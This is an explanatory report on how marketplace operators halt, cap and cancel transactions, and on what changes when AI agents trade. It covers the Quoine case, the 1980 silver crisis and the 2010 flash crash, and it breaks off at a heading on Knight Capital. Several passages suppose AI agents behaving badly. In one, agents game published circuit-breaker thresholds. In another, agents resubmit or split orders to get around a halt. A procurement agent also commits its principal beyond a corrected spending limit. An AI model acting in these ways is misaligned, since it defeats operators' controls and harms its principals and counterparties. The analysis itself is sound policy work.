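# Emergency powers for operators of marketplaces where AI agents trade: halting, capping and cancelling transactions

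## What an operator can do in an emergency, and what changes when the traders are AI agents

Every organised marketplace has an operator, which runs it and sets its rules. Operators include stock exchanges, shopping platforms, payment networks, and the sets of computers (validators) that confirm transactions on a blockchain. They mostly match buyers with sellers and record who owes what, but most also keep some power to intervene when trading goes wrong. They designed those powers for people and, later, for fairly simple trading programs. Some participants are now AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as purchases or trades, without anyone approving each one.

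*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the usual design of an AI agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, takes it with whatever tools it has, reads the result, and starts again. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal.

Emergency powers come in three forms. A halt temporarily stops new transactions for one participant, one product or the whole market. A cap leaves the market open but limits price, size, speed or total holdings. Both can prevent people from making deals they might otherwise have made. In an unwind, the operator cancels, reverses or reprices transactions that the parties have already agreed.

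### Margin, clearing and settlement

Many financial trades are promises to do something later, and whoever makes one may be unable to keep it. Suppose a trader agrees in January to deliver 100 tonnes of metal in April at $20,000 a tonne. If the market price rises to $25,000, the trader has to hand over $2.5 million worth of metal for $2 million. The buyer wants some assurance that the trader can bear that $500,000 loss.

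In the big futures markets, a clearing house acts as a central counterparty, which according to CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, a reference list from a committee of central banks, becomes "the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer". A metal buyer then has a claim on the clearing house and need not care who the seller was. The clearing house takes on the risk that a trader will default, so it collects collateral, called margin. Traders post initial margin at the start to cover what a position could lose between a default and the moment the clearing house has closed it out. The London Metal Exchange (LME) assumes that this takes two days. When prices move against a position, the clearing house demands more margin in a margin call. A trader who cannot meet the call defaults, and the clearing house then closes the position in the market. If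 the trader had sold metal, the clearing house has to buy it while the price is already climbing, which may push the price higher still.

Margin sometimes doesn't cover a defaulter's losses, so clearing houses decide in advance who pays the rest. The LME uses the defaulter's margin first, then the defaulter's contribution to a shared default fund, then some of the clearing house's own money, and finally the other members' contributions to the fund. The exchange sizes that fund by estimating the losses if its two largest clearing members failed in extreme conditions. A large enough failure therefore costs firms that had nothing to do with the trade, which gives the operator a reason to step in before the losses reach them.

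A trade is an agreement, and settlement is when the money and goods change hands, within seconds on some platforms and after several days on others. Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can undo the transfer under the system's rules. The CPMI glossary calls final settlement "a legally defined moment", so it need not be the moment a balance changes on a screen. Some transfers are provisional, and one party keeps a right to revoke them. Before finality, an operator may only have to cancel an entry to unwind a trade. Afterwards it has to arrange a second transfer in the opposite direction, which requires a legal right or the recipient's consent, and the recipient must still have the money.

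### One purchase, step by step

An ordinary purchase shows how the operator's options narrow. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company that wants server hardware authorizes its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace where each supplier has its own selling agent. Suppose the final price will be $18,000.

While the buyer's agent is still searching for a seller, the operator can take almost any action without doing much harm. It can refuse an agent entry, remove a listing, or limit the number of queries an agent sends each minute. If it wrongly excludes a seller, that seller loses a sale, but nobody loses money they already had.

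Then the agents haggle, and the operator can slow their messages, reject offers outside a price range, or halt the talks. Neither side has committed itself, so the loss is still limited to time and opportunity. In Reid and colleagues' story, server maintenance stretches the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's own system. But the agent checked its authority at the beginning and does not check again.

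So the agent places the order, and the seller has every reason to think it has a contract. The operator's last chance to intervene easily comes just before this point. It can require both agents to confirm the terms, which gives the company something to read, or it can hold the order for a clearance period in which either principal may withdraw. After that, stopping the deal means unwinding it. If the deal stands, the company has spent $8,000 more than it meant to, but cancelling it moves the loss to the seller, who may already have set stock aside or hired a subcontractor.

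Payment involves a second operator, the payment network or the buyer's bank, which checks that the buyer has the money and authorises the payment, usually before any money moves. Either operator can still block the transaction, and the payment network can cap the amount. A seller who ships as soon as the payment is authorised therefore risks never being paid.

Finally the payment settles. The marketplace can now debit the seller's account if the rulebook allows it, ask the seller to pay the money back, or refund the buyer from its own funds and try to recover the sum later. If the seller has disappeared, the loss stays with whoever paid the refund, or with the buyer if nobody did. The servers may already be installed by then, and correcting the ledger will not return them. On a financial exchange, a clearing house steps in between the two sides once they have traded, but this purchase has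 no clearing house and no default fund to spread the loss. Reid and colleagues point out more generally that once a commitment crosses from one organisation to another, neither can reverse it alone. The two must then rely on cooperation, a dispute process or the courts, all of which work at human speed or slower.

### Where the power comes from

An operator's power has three sources: contract, statute and technical control of the system. They do not always coincide.

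The contract is the rulebook that participants accept as a condition of entry. For example, Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* require any AI agent that uses Amazon's services to identify itself as automated, comply with an agent policy, and "cease access if Amazon requests". Sellers accept these terms by continuing to sell. The replies under the notice show that the scope of the rules depends on definitions. One seller asked whether they would cover software that only fetches pending orders and sends back tracking numbers, and another asked about a service that claims reimbursements. A contract also only obliges the agent's owner to withdraw it, and does not itself stop the software.

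Statute matters most in finance. The London Metal Exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, rests on both contract law and legislation, according to its *CPMI IOSCO Disclosure Document 2024* (2024). It is a recognised clearing house under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and a designated system under the Settlement Finality Regulations of 1999, which stop insolvency law from undoing transfers inside the system. A shopping platform usually has no comparable statute behind its emergency powers and relies on its terms of use.

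Technical control is the simplest of the three. Whoever runs the servers can refuse an order or edit a balance, whether or not the rules permit it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where the traders were programs, best shows the difference between being able to unwind a trade and being entitled to.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, continually posting offers to buy and sell so that others could trade. It estimated that it accounted for about 98% of market-making trades on the platform. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that posted its offers. The program stopped, and over six days the existing offers ran down. On 19 April the platform's software calculated, from the few prices left, that two traders who had borrowed ether from Quoine no longer had enough collateral.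 To repay the loans, it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. The ether came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few orders to work from, while the going rate was about 0.04.

B2C2 made thirteen trades on Quoine's platform at roughly 250 times the market price, receiving 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The platform settled the trades automatically, and Quoine reversed them the next day.

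Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge found that this statement had never become part of the contract. Quoine had complete control of the accounts, but the majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that no term, express or implied, entitled it to cancel the trades, and it lost the contract claim.

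### Protection for the market, uncertainty for the deal

The trial judge thought that the irreversibility clause brought certainty to the platform and let traders know which risks they bore. If an operator may cancel any trade at an abnormal price, every trader has to guess which prices count as abnormal. The reversal is still easy to sympathise with, because nobody had decided that ether was worth 10 bitcoin and the two borrowers stood to lose a fortune through someone else's forgotten update.

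The basic conflict in all emergency powers is that they protect the market as a whole but make each deal in it less certain. The uncertainty also spreads beyond the two parties to a deal. A trader who sells in one market often buys in another to cover the sale, and if the operator cancels the sale, the trader still has the purchase. The hardware supplier who has hired a subcontractor is in much the same position.

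It also matters who decides. Quoine had caused the fault, had lent the two buyers their ether, and acted with what the court called the "strenuous encouragement" of one of them. Even a correct decision looks bad when the operator is in that position. Clear rules written in advance would help, since traders could then price the risk of cancellation, but traders can also exploit a published threshold. Circuit breakers are halts or slowdowns that start automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Where they guard a resource that many agents share, Reid and colleagues want the trigger conditions hidden from participants so that agents cannot game them. That is a reasonable defence, but it gives up some of the certainty that the Singapore judge valued.

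### What may be different when the traders are agents

AI agents plausibly differ in five ways from the traders that operators are used to. All five differences are hypotheses. As of mid-2026, agents seldom dealt directly with other companies' agents, so the arguments rest largely on how the software works and on analogies with older markets.

The most obvious change is speed. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They conclude that guardrails have to be in place beforehand because live human oversight will often be impossible. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain with one another faster and faster to get their users better terms. If they are right, an emergency committee that meets by telephone will act too late, and operators will have to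 rely mostly on automatic caps and halts. Trading programs have been this fast for years, but fast feedback may be new in places such as retail or insurance, where operators have had little reason to build a halt.

A less familiar problem is that a firm can start many copies of one agent, and the copies may not last long or keep a stable identity. Reid and colleagues note that reputation systems fail if an agent can come back under a new name. A cap on each participant's holdings would have the same weakness, since it would do little to limit a principal who can appear as fifty participants.

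Agents may also react alike because they run on the same few models. Reid and colleagues imagine a market for insurance or household energy in which one seller trims its price and a large population of consumer agents switches to it at once. The overwhelmed seller raises its price, so the agents all switch to the next-cheapest provider, which is overwhelmed and raises its price too. Suspending a single participant would not help in such a market, and the operator would need a measure that covers everyone. But agents that share a model may well behave differently if they have different budgets and instructions, and experiments are needed to find out whether they herd in practice.

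Automatic retries could make a halt less effective. An agent can try another way when a step fails, and its software treats a rejected order as a failed step. The agent might resubmit every second, split the order into smaller pieces, or go to a different marketplace. When the halt ends, the operator could face a queue of stale or duplicate orders. How often this would happen depends on how developers write the retry rules, and an operator could perhaps prevent much of it by telling agents clearly that trading has stopped and when to return.

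The last hypothesis is that the human principal may not be watching. This matters for unwinding trades because a claim of mistake depends on what somebody knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. The trial judge could therefore ask what its programmer had in mind when he wrote it, and the Singapore Court of Appeal treated the program's determinism as significant. With a language-model agent, there may be no person who chose the price or the rule that produced it.

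It matters for halts too, because a halt is meant partly to let people check their information and reconsider. An agent whose principal is asleep will resume after the pause with the same instructions and, unless the data have changed, will probably place the same order. A one-day hold would have saved the company buying servers only if someone there had read the message.

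## Silver, 1979–1980: exchanges change the rules against the largest buyers

In the winter of 1979–80, the two main American silver futures exchanges, COMEX in New York and the Chicago Board of Trade, acted against a few traders who held a large share of the world's silver. They first capped how much a trader could hold, then restricted who could buy at all. Within ten weeks of the second step, the price of silver had fallen by three quarters.

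A silver futures contract was a promise to deliver or accept 5,000 ounces in a named month. The buyer was "long" and gained when the price rose, while the seller was "short" and gained when it fell. Most traders got out before the month arrived by making the opposite trade, but a long could insist on receiving the metal, and a short then had to find it. The spot price was the price of a contract due immediately.

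### How the Hunts built their position

Bunker and Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oilman, began buying silver in the early 1970s at around $2 an ounce because they thought it was underpriced. *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what followed. In July 1979 the family set up a Bermuda company, IMIC, in which two Saudi partners held half the votes. By the new year the brothers and IMIC had raised their holding from 123 million ounces to 195 million, about 15% of the estimated world stock. The price rose from under $10 an ounce in July to $34.45 on 31 December, and briefly passed $50 on 17 January 1980.

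About half of the holding was in futures, where a margin deposit of $30,000 controlled silver worth more than $170,000. Futures traders settle their gains and losses in cash every day. Each $1 rise in the price therefore brought the brothers and IMIC about $97 million, which the shorts paid through the clearing houses and brokers. By the end of the year, Bunker and Herbert had collected about $1.4 billion this way, which they could spend on more silver.

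A second group, mostly foreign investors trading through the firm Conti Commodity, held as many as 7,741 long contracts. Investigators never established whether the two groups were connected.

The exchanges worried most about delivery. In late December 1979 the two groups owned more than half of the silver in COMEX's licensed depositories, and their long contracts for March covered 122% of all the silver stored there. These figures come from *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010), written by the general counsel of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. If the two groups had demanded delivery on all their contracts, the shorts would have had to bring in silver from elsewhere or buy it from the groups at whatever price they asked. Someone who controls both the metal and the right to demand it has a corner. A squeeze is the rush by shorts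 to close their positions. It can also happen without a corner, and one hit the London nickel market in 2022.

### Higher margins and position limits

CFTC staff warned in October 1979 that the Hunts might own as much as half of the silver traded in Chicago and New York. The commissioners were divided and did nothing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009), so the early decisions fell to the exchanges, which began by raising margin requirements. The House Agriculture Committee's report *Futures Trading Act of 1982*, in a copy from the law firm Reed Smith, records six increases in the minimum initial margin at COMEX and seven in Chicago between August 1979 and March 1980.

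The early margin increases did little to slow the Hunts, because they received cash every day that silver rose. The increases were harder on short sellers, who had to find the extra deposit while already covering their losses. When a short seller defaulted, the resulting forced purchase pushed the price up further. Raising margin to restrain a rich buyer in a rising market can therefore help that buyer for a while.

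Position limits, which cap the number of contracts one speculator may hold, addressed the problem more directly. Chicago set a limit of 600 contracts, or 3 million ounces, on 25 October 1979. COMEX had no such limit until 7 January 1980, when it allowed 500 contracts in the nearest months and 2,000 across all months. For ten weeks, a trader who had reached the limit in Chicago could keep buying in New York. COMEX explained in January that silver was leaving its depositories, and that as a result a "previously acceptable magnitude of positions became unacceptable". This was a reasonable argument about risk, but it did not help traders who had built positions under the old rules. The SEC staff noted that some of the new limits were retroactive.

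Berkovitz and the House committee both describe the 7 January measure as position limits, and Berkovitz gives the numbers. Popular histories call it "Silver Rule 7" and disagree about its contents. APMEX's *Silver Thursday*, a page by a bullion dealer, describes heavy restrictions on buying with borrowed money. BullionVault (2026), another dealer, carries an account that says the rule essentially banned most new purchases. Both versions are wrong, probably because they confuse the limits with two other measures. The exchanges also raised margins that winter, and COMEX shut out most new buyers two weeks later.

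A cap on each trader also requires the exchange to know who the trader is. The SEC staff counted 21 Hunt relatives and related entities that held or traded silver, and the family used about 20 brokerage firms. The brokers had no clear idea what the Hunts held elsewhere, because they neither insisted that the Hunts tell them nor asked one another. On 23 January COMEX told the brokers to combine the accounts of four family members and IMIC when applying the limits.

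The limits had no visible effect on the price at first. Silver settled at $38.75 on COMEX on 11 January and at $48.70 six days later.

### How liquidation-only trading pushes a price down

On Monday 21 January COMEX restricted silver futures to liquidation-only trading, which meant traders could close existing positions but not open new ones. It exempted genuine hedges, meaning futures that offset silver a business owns or expects to buy. The Chicago exchange did the same the next morning for the January, February and March contracts, and ordered traders to cut their February positions by 25% in each of the next four weeks.

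Excluding new buyers pushes the price down. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that holders want to sell 100 contracts at $44. On an ordinary day, newcomers who expect silver to rise might buy 60 of them, and shorts who want to close their positions might buy the other 40. Once the exchange excludes the newcomers, only 40 contracts have buyers at that price. The price has to fall until more shorts are willing to close, or until some holders decide not to sell.

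The rule also keeps out new short sellers, so in principle it could push a price either way, but in silver the longs were under more pressure. A trader who holds a March contract and doesn't want the metal normally sells the contract and buys one for a later month. Buying the later contract opens a new position, which COMEX now prohibited, so the holder had to sell outright or pay the full price of 5,000 ounces. Most of the big shorts were dealers with silver in their vaults, who could wait or deliver it. The hedging exception also let owners of silver sell new contracts, although a manufacturer that needed silver could use the exception to buy.

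When holders of long positions cannot meet their margin calls, brokers have to sell their contracts into the same restricted market. These sales push the price down further, which triggers a margin call for the next-weakest holder.

On 22 January the spot price fell by about $10, to $34. In testimony reprinted in The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert Hunt later told Congress that the exchanges had turned him into "a seller without buyers" and that the whole collapse followed inevitably from their actions. The timing of that first fall supports his argument, but the rest of the price record weakens it. Silver had already come down from its peak before the rule could have had much effect, and after the drop it settled between $31 and $38.50 for more than six weeks. High prices had also reduced industrial demand and led people to sell silver they already owned.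 The House committee thought the short-term effect of the exchanges' actions was mostly unclear, but that over a longer period they made it difficult for the big buyers to acquire more silver through futures. I would not attribute the whole March collapse to a January rule, given these dates, and the Hunts' own borrowing explains much of what came next.

### From $34 to $10.80

The Hunts mostly took delivery of maturing contracts instead of selling them, and paid for the metal although they had already withdrawn their earlier gains. The limits applied only to futures, so the brothers could still acquire more physical silver through private deals.

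The largest was with a subsidiary of Engelhard, a metals company. The subsidiary was short about 12,000 contracts as a hedge against its own silver, so each $1 rise in the price per ounce cost it about $60 million in cash. It feared further margin calls of up to $3 billion. In mid-January it agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces for about $1.04 billion and took over contracts from them that cancelled part of its short position. The Hunts owed $434 million of the price on 31 March.

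As silver fell, cash flowed out of the brothers' accounts instead of in. According to the SEC staff, they increased their silver-related borrowing from $522 million to $1.4 billion between 17 January and 27 March. As the American exchanges tightened their rules, the brothers also looked to trade and borrow in Europe. Barclays turned them down in early March, partly because they offered so much silver as collateral that selling it would have destroyed its value.

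The silver price began falling again on 10 March, and within days the Hunts were missing margin calls at two brokers, Merrill Lynch and Bache. Both firms accepted silver instead of cash, but they still had to pay the clearing houses in cash, because a broker that belongs to a clearing house guarantees its customers' trades. Bache was paying out $22.5 million a day. On 25 and 26 March the Hunts told their brokers that they could not pay any more.

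The exchanges' own rules made the position harder to manage. COMEX let the price of later-month contracts fall by only $1 a day, while the spot price could fall freely. By 27 March the average gap between the two prices was $13.26. Nobody would buy the later contracts at the official price, but brokers still used it to value customers' accounts, so the recorded losses were smaller than the real ones. On 28 March one IMIC account at Merrill Lynch appeared to have a credit of $64 million, but at spot prices it had a deficit of more than $80 million.

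The other problem was that margin was fixed in dollars. In February COMEX had doubled the deposit on positions as large as the Hunts' to $60,000 a contract at certain firms. Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture* puts the spot price at $15.80 on 26 March, which made a contract worth $79,000. The deposit had risen from less than a fifth of a contract's value in December to about three quarters. COMEX cut margins by a third that day after a request from Bache, and the cut freed about $80 million for the firm. The SEC staff objected that an exchange could use margin in this way to help particular participants.

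Silver fell to $10.80 on Thursday 27 March. COMEX opened the market as usual that morning, and the brokers began selling the Hunts' positions. The next day the CFTC voted not to suspend trading. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told Congress that officials had carefully considered special action on the silver market and decided against it. A halt might have calmed people, but it would also have left the brokers unable to sell the Hunts' contracts. By Friday evening five of the six securities brokers involved had sold almost all of the futures.

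The Hunts still owed about $1.75 billion on silver, not counting margin calls, and the payment to Engelhard was due on Monday. Engelhard accepted silver and a share of the brothers' Arctic oil licences instead. Thirteen banks then lent $1.1 billion to Placid Oil, a company owned by Hunt family trusts, which paid off the brothers' silver debts. The brokers with unpaid balances recovered their money because the family had an oil company to pledge, which few defaulting traders have.

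### The boards' own positions

The people who voted for these rules traded silver themselves. The Hunts and others alleged that exchange governors, or the firms they worked for, held large short positions and wanted the price to fall. The CFTC reviewed the exchanges and reported in 1982 that it had found no evidence proving that any board member had a conflict of interest.

The House committee found that COMEX governors with reportable silver futures were mostly net short on the days when the board imposed the position limits and liquidation-only trading. But they reported the large short positions as hedges. Counting their physical silver, the governors as a group for most of the period owned more than they had sold, so on paper a lower price would have cost them money. In Chicago, most of the governors who traded silver held roughly equal long and short positions.

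The committee recognised that this defence is incomplete. A dealer who owns silver and is short futures has no overall loss when silver rises, but must cover the futures losses in cash immediately and receives nothing for the metal until it is sold. Engelhard's fear of a $3 billion margin call shows how serious this could be, even for a fully hedged firm. A fall in the silver price would have eased the cash demands on any governor in the same position.

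The exchanges still had good reason to act. The two groups' contracts exceeded the silver available to meet them, and the CFTC was pressing the boards to act. The CFTC accused the Hunts of manipulation in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989) reported that Bunker Hunt settled that year with a $10 million penalty and a ban on commodity trading. The governors may well have made a defensible decision that also happened to help them. The House committee thought that even the appearance of a conflict of interest did great damage, and doubted that people with money in a market could regulate it objectively.

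### What US law asks of an exchange

American law gives futures exchanges wide emergency powers. Under the rules in force in the early 1980s, a governing board could adopt a temporary emergency rule by a two-thirds vote without prior approval, if it promptly notified the CFTC and explained its decision. The regulations counted a threatened corner, a squeeze or an "undue concentration of positions" as an emergency. They expressly allowed exchanges to limit trading to liquidation, suspend trading, or close contracts at a fixed price. The Commodity Exchange Act now requires exchanges to have rules for emergencies and to minimise conflicts of interest in their decisions.

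The CFTC can also act itself. In January 1980, while silver was still climbing, it halted several grain markets for two days after President Carter stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union. The pause gave traders time to learn how the government would compensate farmers, which it had not yet announced. Silver traders were not waiting for any such announcement, so a two-day halt would have left holdings just as concentrated.

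Courts have had to decide how closely to examine such choices, as the Second Circuit did in *Sam Wong & Son, Inc. v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), a case about potato contracts. In one week of March 1979, 29 of 32 truckloads delivered under the exchange's contracts failed inspection in New York. The exchange's board met from 9.15 in the evening until 4.30 the next morning. It considered its members' possible conflicts of interest, then voted to suspend the April and May contracts and close every open position at the previous day's prices.

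Traders on both sides sued. Sam Wong & Son, which was short, complained that the exchange should have acted months earlier. Anthony Spinale, who was long and stood to make more money, objected to the timing of the intervention, or at least to how drastic it was. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of both claims. To win damages over a discretionary decision, a trader had to show that the exchange acted in bad faith, for example because its governors were mainly serving their own interests.

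Congress had moved in the same direction in 1982, when it let traders sue exchanges for failing to enforce their rules but required proof of bad faith, which is a heavy burden. LexPlug's *Grossman v. Citrus Associates of New York Cotton Exchange, Inc*, a summary of a 1990 case about orange juice futures, states that a trader suing an exchange for failing to step in must allege specific facts showing that the exchange had an ulterior motive and actually knew of the manipulation. Boards can therefore act quickly without fearing a lawsuit from whichever side loses, but a trader who suspects self-dealing needs evidence held mostly by the exchange.

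## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012: which trades were cancelled and which stood

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The exchanges then had to decide which trades would stand, and they cancelled 20,761. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, made four million unintended trades, and the exchanges left most of them in place.

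### Half an hour in May

Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. one large investor began selling E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The final report by the CFTC and the SEC, published that September, put the order at 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

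Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, buy those contracts but don't want to keep them, so they resell them to one another and volume rises to 40,000. The program now sells 3,600, although no new investor has started buying. According to the final report, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch and ended it holding only about 200 more than before.

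The sale alone cannot explain the crash. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by CFTC and SEC staff, notes that the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. It also reports far more orders to sell E-minis than to buy them between 2.30 and 2.45, and signs that some active traders had partly withdrawn. The final report called the seller only a "large fundamental investor". CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the press had widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market. In 2015 US prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included using programs for spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel.

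By 2.42 the Dow Jones average of 30 large companies was down 3.9% from the previous day's close. Five minutes later it was down 9.16%, still too small a fall to trigger the market-wide trading halt, as the SEC's chair told Congress that month.

The futures exchange, CME, had a more sensitive safeguard. Stop-loss orders become orders to sell at any available price once the market falls to a chosen level. CME's software checked whether the next trade would trigger a chain of these orders and move the E-mini's price by more than six points. CME called that span the "no bust" range ("bust" is traders' slang for cancel), and it tried to stop trading before prices moved outside it, where trades might have to be cancelled. At 2:45:28 it paused the E-mini for five seconds, after which the price rebounded.

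CME Group told Congress that the pause in futures trading had helped the recovery, noting that share prices, which had no such protection, kept falling while futures held steady. The timing is consistent with this, although CME has an obvious reason to credit its own software. The pause did not directly protect shareholders, and all but 300 of the trades that exchanges later cancelled took place at 2.45 or later.

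### Shares at a cent and at $100,000

Many exchanges required their market makers to post both a buying and a selling price at all times. A market maker who didn't want to trade could satisfy the rule with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at nearly $100,000. Nobody expected to trade at those prices. But once the serious buyers had gone, the exchanges matched orders to sell at any price with the next offer to buy, which was sometimes a stub quote.

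Bids for shares in Accenture, a consulting firm that had traded near $40, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Within the same second, some buyers paid over $30 and others paid one cent. Shares in Sotheby's, the auction house, traded at $99,999.9999 just after 2:57 p.m.

The worst prices clustered in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and whose shares trade on an exchange. ETFs made up 227 of the 326 securities in which exchanges cancelled trades. CFTC and SEC staff suspected several causes, including market makers who could no longer hedge and stop-loss orders from small investors. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main market for nearly all ETFs, because it was responding too slowly.

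The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in any share whose price moved too fast, and none of its trades were cancelled. Critics thought the slowdown had made matters worse by sending orders from impatient traders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. That may be true of some shares, but it cannot be the main explanation for the extreme prices, because nearly 83% of the affected securities did not trade on the New York exchange.

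### The 60% line

American exchanges may cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one so far from the prevailing price that their rules treat it as a mistake. For ordinary errors in one or a few securities, they typically used a threshold of 10% to 20%. After the flash crash, they agreed on a threshold of 60% from the last price at or before 2.40 p.m.

The cancelled trades involved 5.6 million shares, worth $212 million at the earlier prices. They were a small part of the day's trading, since investors made more than seven million trades between 2.40 and 3.00 alone. Lowering the threshold to 10% would have roughly doubled the number of cancelled trades, even before counting ordinary shares, because 21,661 ETF trades took place in those twenty minutes at losses between 10% and 60%. Some of those prices probably reflected genuine attempts to value assets in a panic. The exchanges had no good way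 to tell these from accidents, but a high threshold at least limited cancellation to prices that almost nobody would defend.

The 60% cutoff was hard on sellers whose trades fell just short of it. Suppose an investor held 1,000 shares of a fund that stood at $50 at 2.40. If a stop-loss order sold them at $20, a fall of exactly 60%, the exchange cancelled the trade and the investor got the shares back. If it sold them at $20.50, a fall of 59%, the trade stood, so the buyer kept the shares and the investor lost $29,500 of their earlier value. In ETFs alone, 1,148 trades were made at prices that had fallen between 50% and 60%. Sellers received about $7.7 million for shares that had been worth between $15 million and $19 million a few minutes earlier.

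The exchanges also cancelled no trades in Procter & Gamble, a well-known consumer goods company, whose shares fell 36% to $39.37 and were back above $60 about a minute later. Anyone who sold 1,000 shares at the bottom lost around $22,000 compared with the 2:40 p.m. price.

The cancellations protected some trading firms as well as careless small investors. About 42% of the cancelled trades were short sales, in which the seller sells shares it doesn't own, usually borrowed ones, and must buy them back later. Between 2.50 and 2.55 p.m., short sales made up about 90% of the cancelled trades at five cents or less. A firm that sold a $40 share short for a cent would have had to pay about $40 to buy it back, so cancellation saved some firms from large losses caused by the instructions they had given their own programs.

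### Half of a hedged pair

Cancellation could also hurt someone who had helped to steady the market. Suppose a trader notices at 2.48 that a fund normally worth $50 is selling for $19, while the shares it holds are still worth $46 for each fund share. She buys 10,000 fund shares and sells the matching basket of shares short. If the market falls further, her gain on the basket offsets her loss on the fund. Whichever way the market moves, she expects to make $27 a share, or $270,000, once the fund's price comes back into line with the value of its holdings.

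The exchange then cancels her purchase because $19 is 62% below $50. Her short sale at $46 stands because it is only 8% below the earlier value of the basket. By the close the basket has recovered to $49. She has to buy it back for $3 a share more than she received, and loses $30,000 on a trade that carried little market risk when she made it.

It's hard to feel very sorry about the missing $270,000, which would have come from a seller's mistake. The $30,000 matters more for the next crash. Her buying pushed the fund's price towards its proper value, which was what the market needed. At 2.48 she could not know which trades the exchanges would cancel, because they had not yet decided. If she closed her short position early, expecting them to cancel the purchase, and they let it stand, she would be exposed to a further fall, so the safest choice was not to buy at all.

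Many traders interviewed for the agencies' final report made much the same complaint, objecting to the 60% cutoff and to the opaque way the exchanges had set it. The report warned that uncertainty about cancellation can make firms less willing to offer prices. Nobody measured how many buyers stayed away for this reason on 6 May, so how much it contributed to the crash is unknown.

### The rules in 2026

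In September 2010, the SEC approved new rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades as a trial. The exchanges made the rules permanent in 2022 and sharply narrowed them, according to a Nasdaq filing published by the SEC (2022). By then, they had price bands that reject orders outside a range around a recent price, which they had introduced after the crash along with new automatic halts. A trade inside the bands during ordinary hours now stands, as MIAX (2022), another exchange operator, told its members.

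An exchange can still review a trade in ordinary hours if the share has no price bands, if the bands were unavailable, if a technical fault let the trade through outside them, or if the trade took place after an official halt began. It can also correct a mistaken reference price, for example after a company splits its shares.

The thresholds below come from *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers. They apply to trades outside ordinary hours (9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m.) and to the few shares without price bands. The reference price is normally the last sale before the disputed trade.

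| Situation | Ordinary hours, shares without price bands | Outside ordinary hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

A single evening trade in a $60 stock can be cancelled if it is 6% away from the reference price, but when the same error affects twenty stocks, the threshold is 30%. The higher threshold protects more trades when more people have relied on them, and it gives anyone buying in a broad crash some idea of which trades will stand. But in these larger events, officials choose the review period and the reference price afterwards, together with the other markets, so a trade that would stand at 29% below one reference price might be 31% below another and be cancelled.

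The *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, a smaller American exchange, requires a broker to ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. The exchange may accept a request up to an hour after the trade if the price was off by more than three times the threshold. It generally rules within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest by the start of ordinary trading the next day. A broker who disagrees with the ruling has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer and two member firms, none connected to either side, and pays $500 if the panel upholds the decision. Brokers cannot appeal when several markets have ruled together, because the rule gives priority to settling the matter at once.

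These limits would have shortened the wait for the trader in the example, but an hour is still long for anyone whose programs make hundreds of trades a minute. An agent that buys stock and resells it within seconds would make many more trades before it received notice that its first purchase had been cancelled.

In April 2026 the SEC approved 23-hour weekday trading on Nasdaq, which will apply its clearly-erroneous rules at night too, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). In August the SEC approved temporary overnight price bands in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands will run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the exchanges are preparing for 6 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026).

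### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

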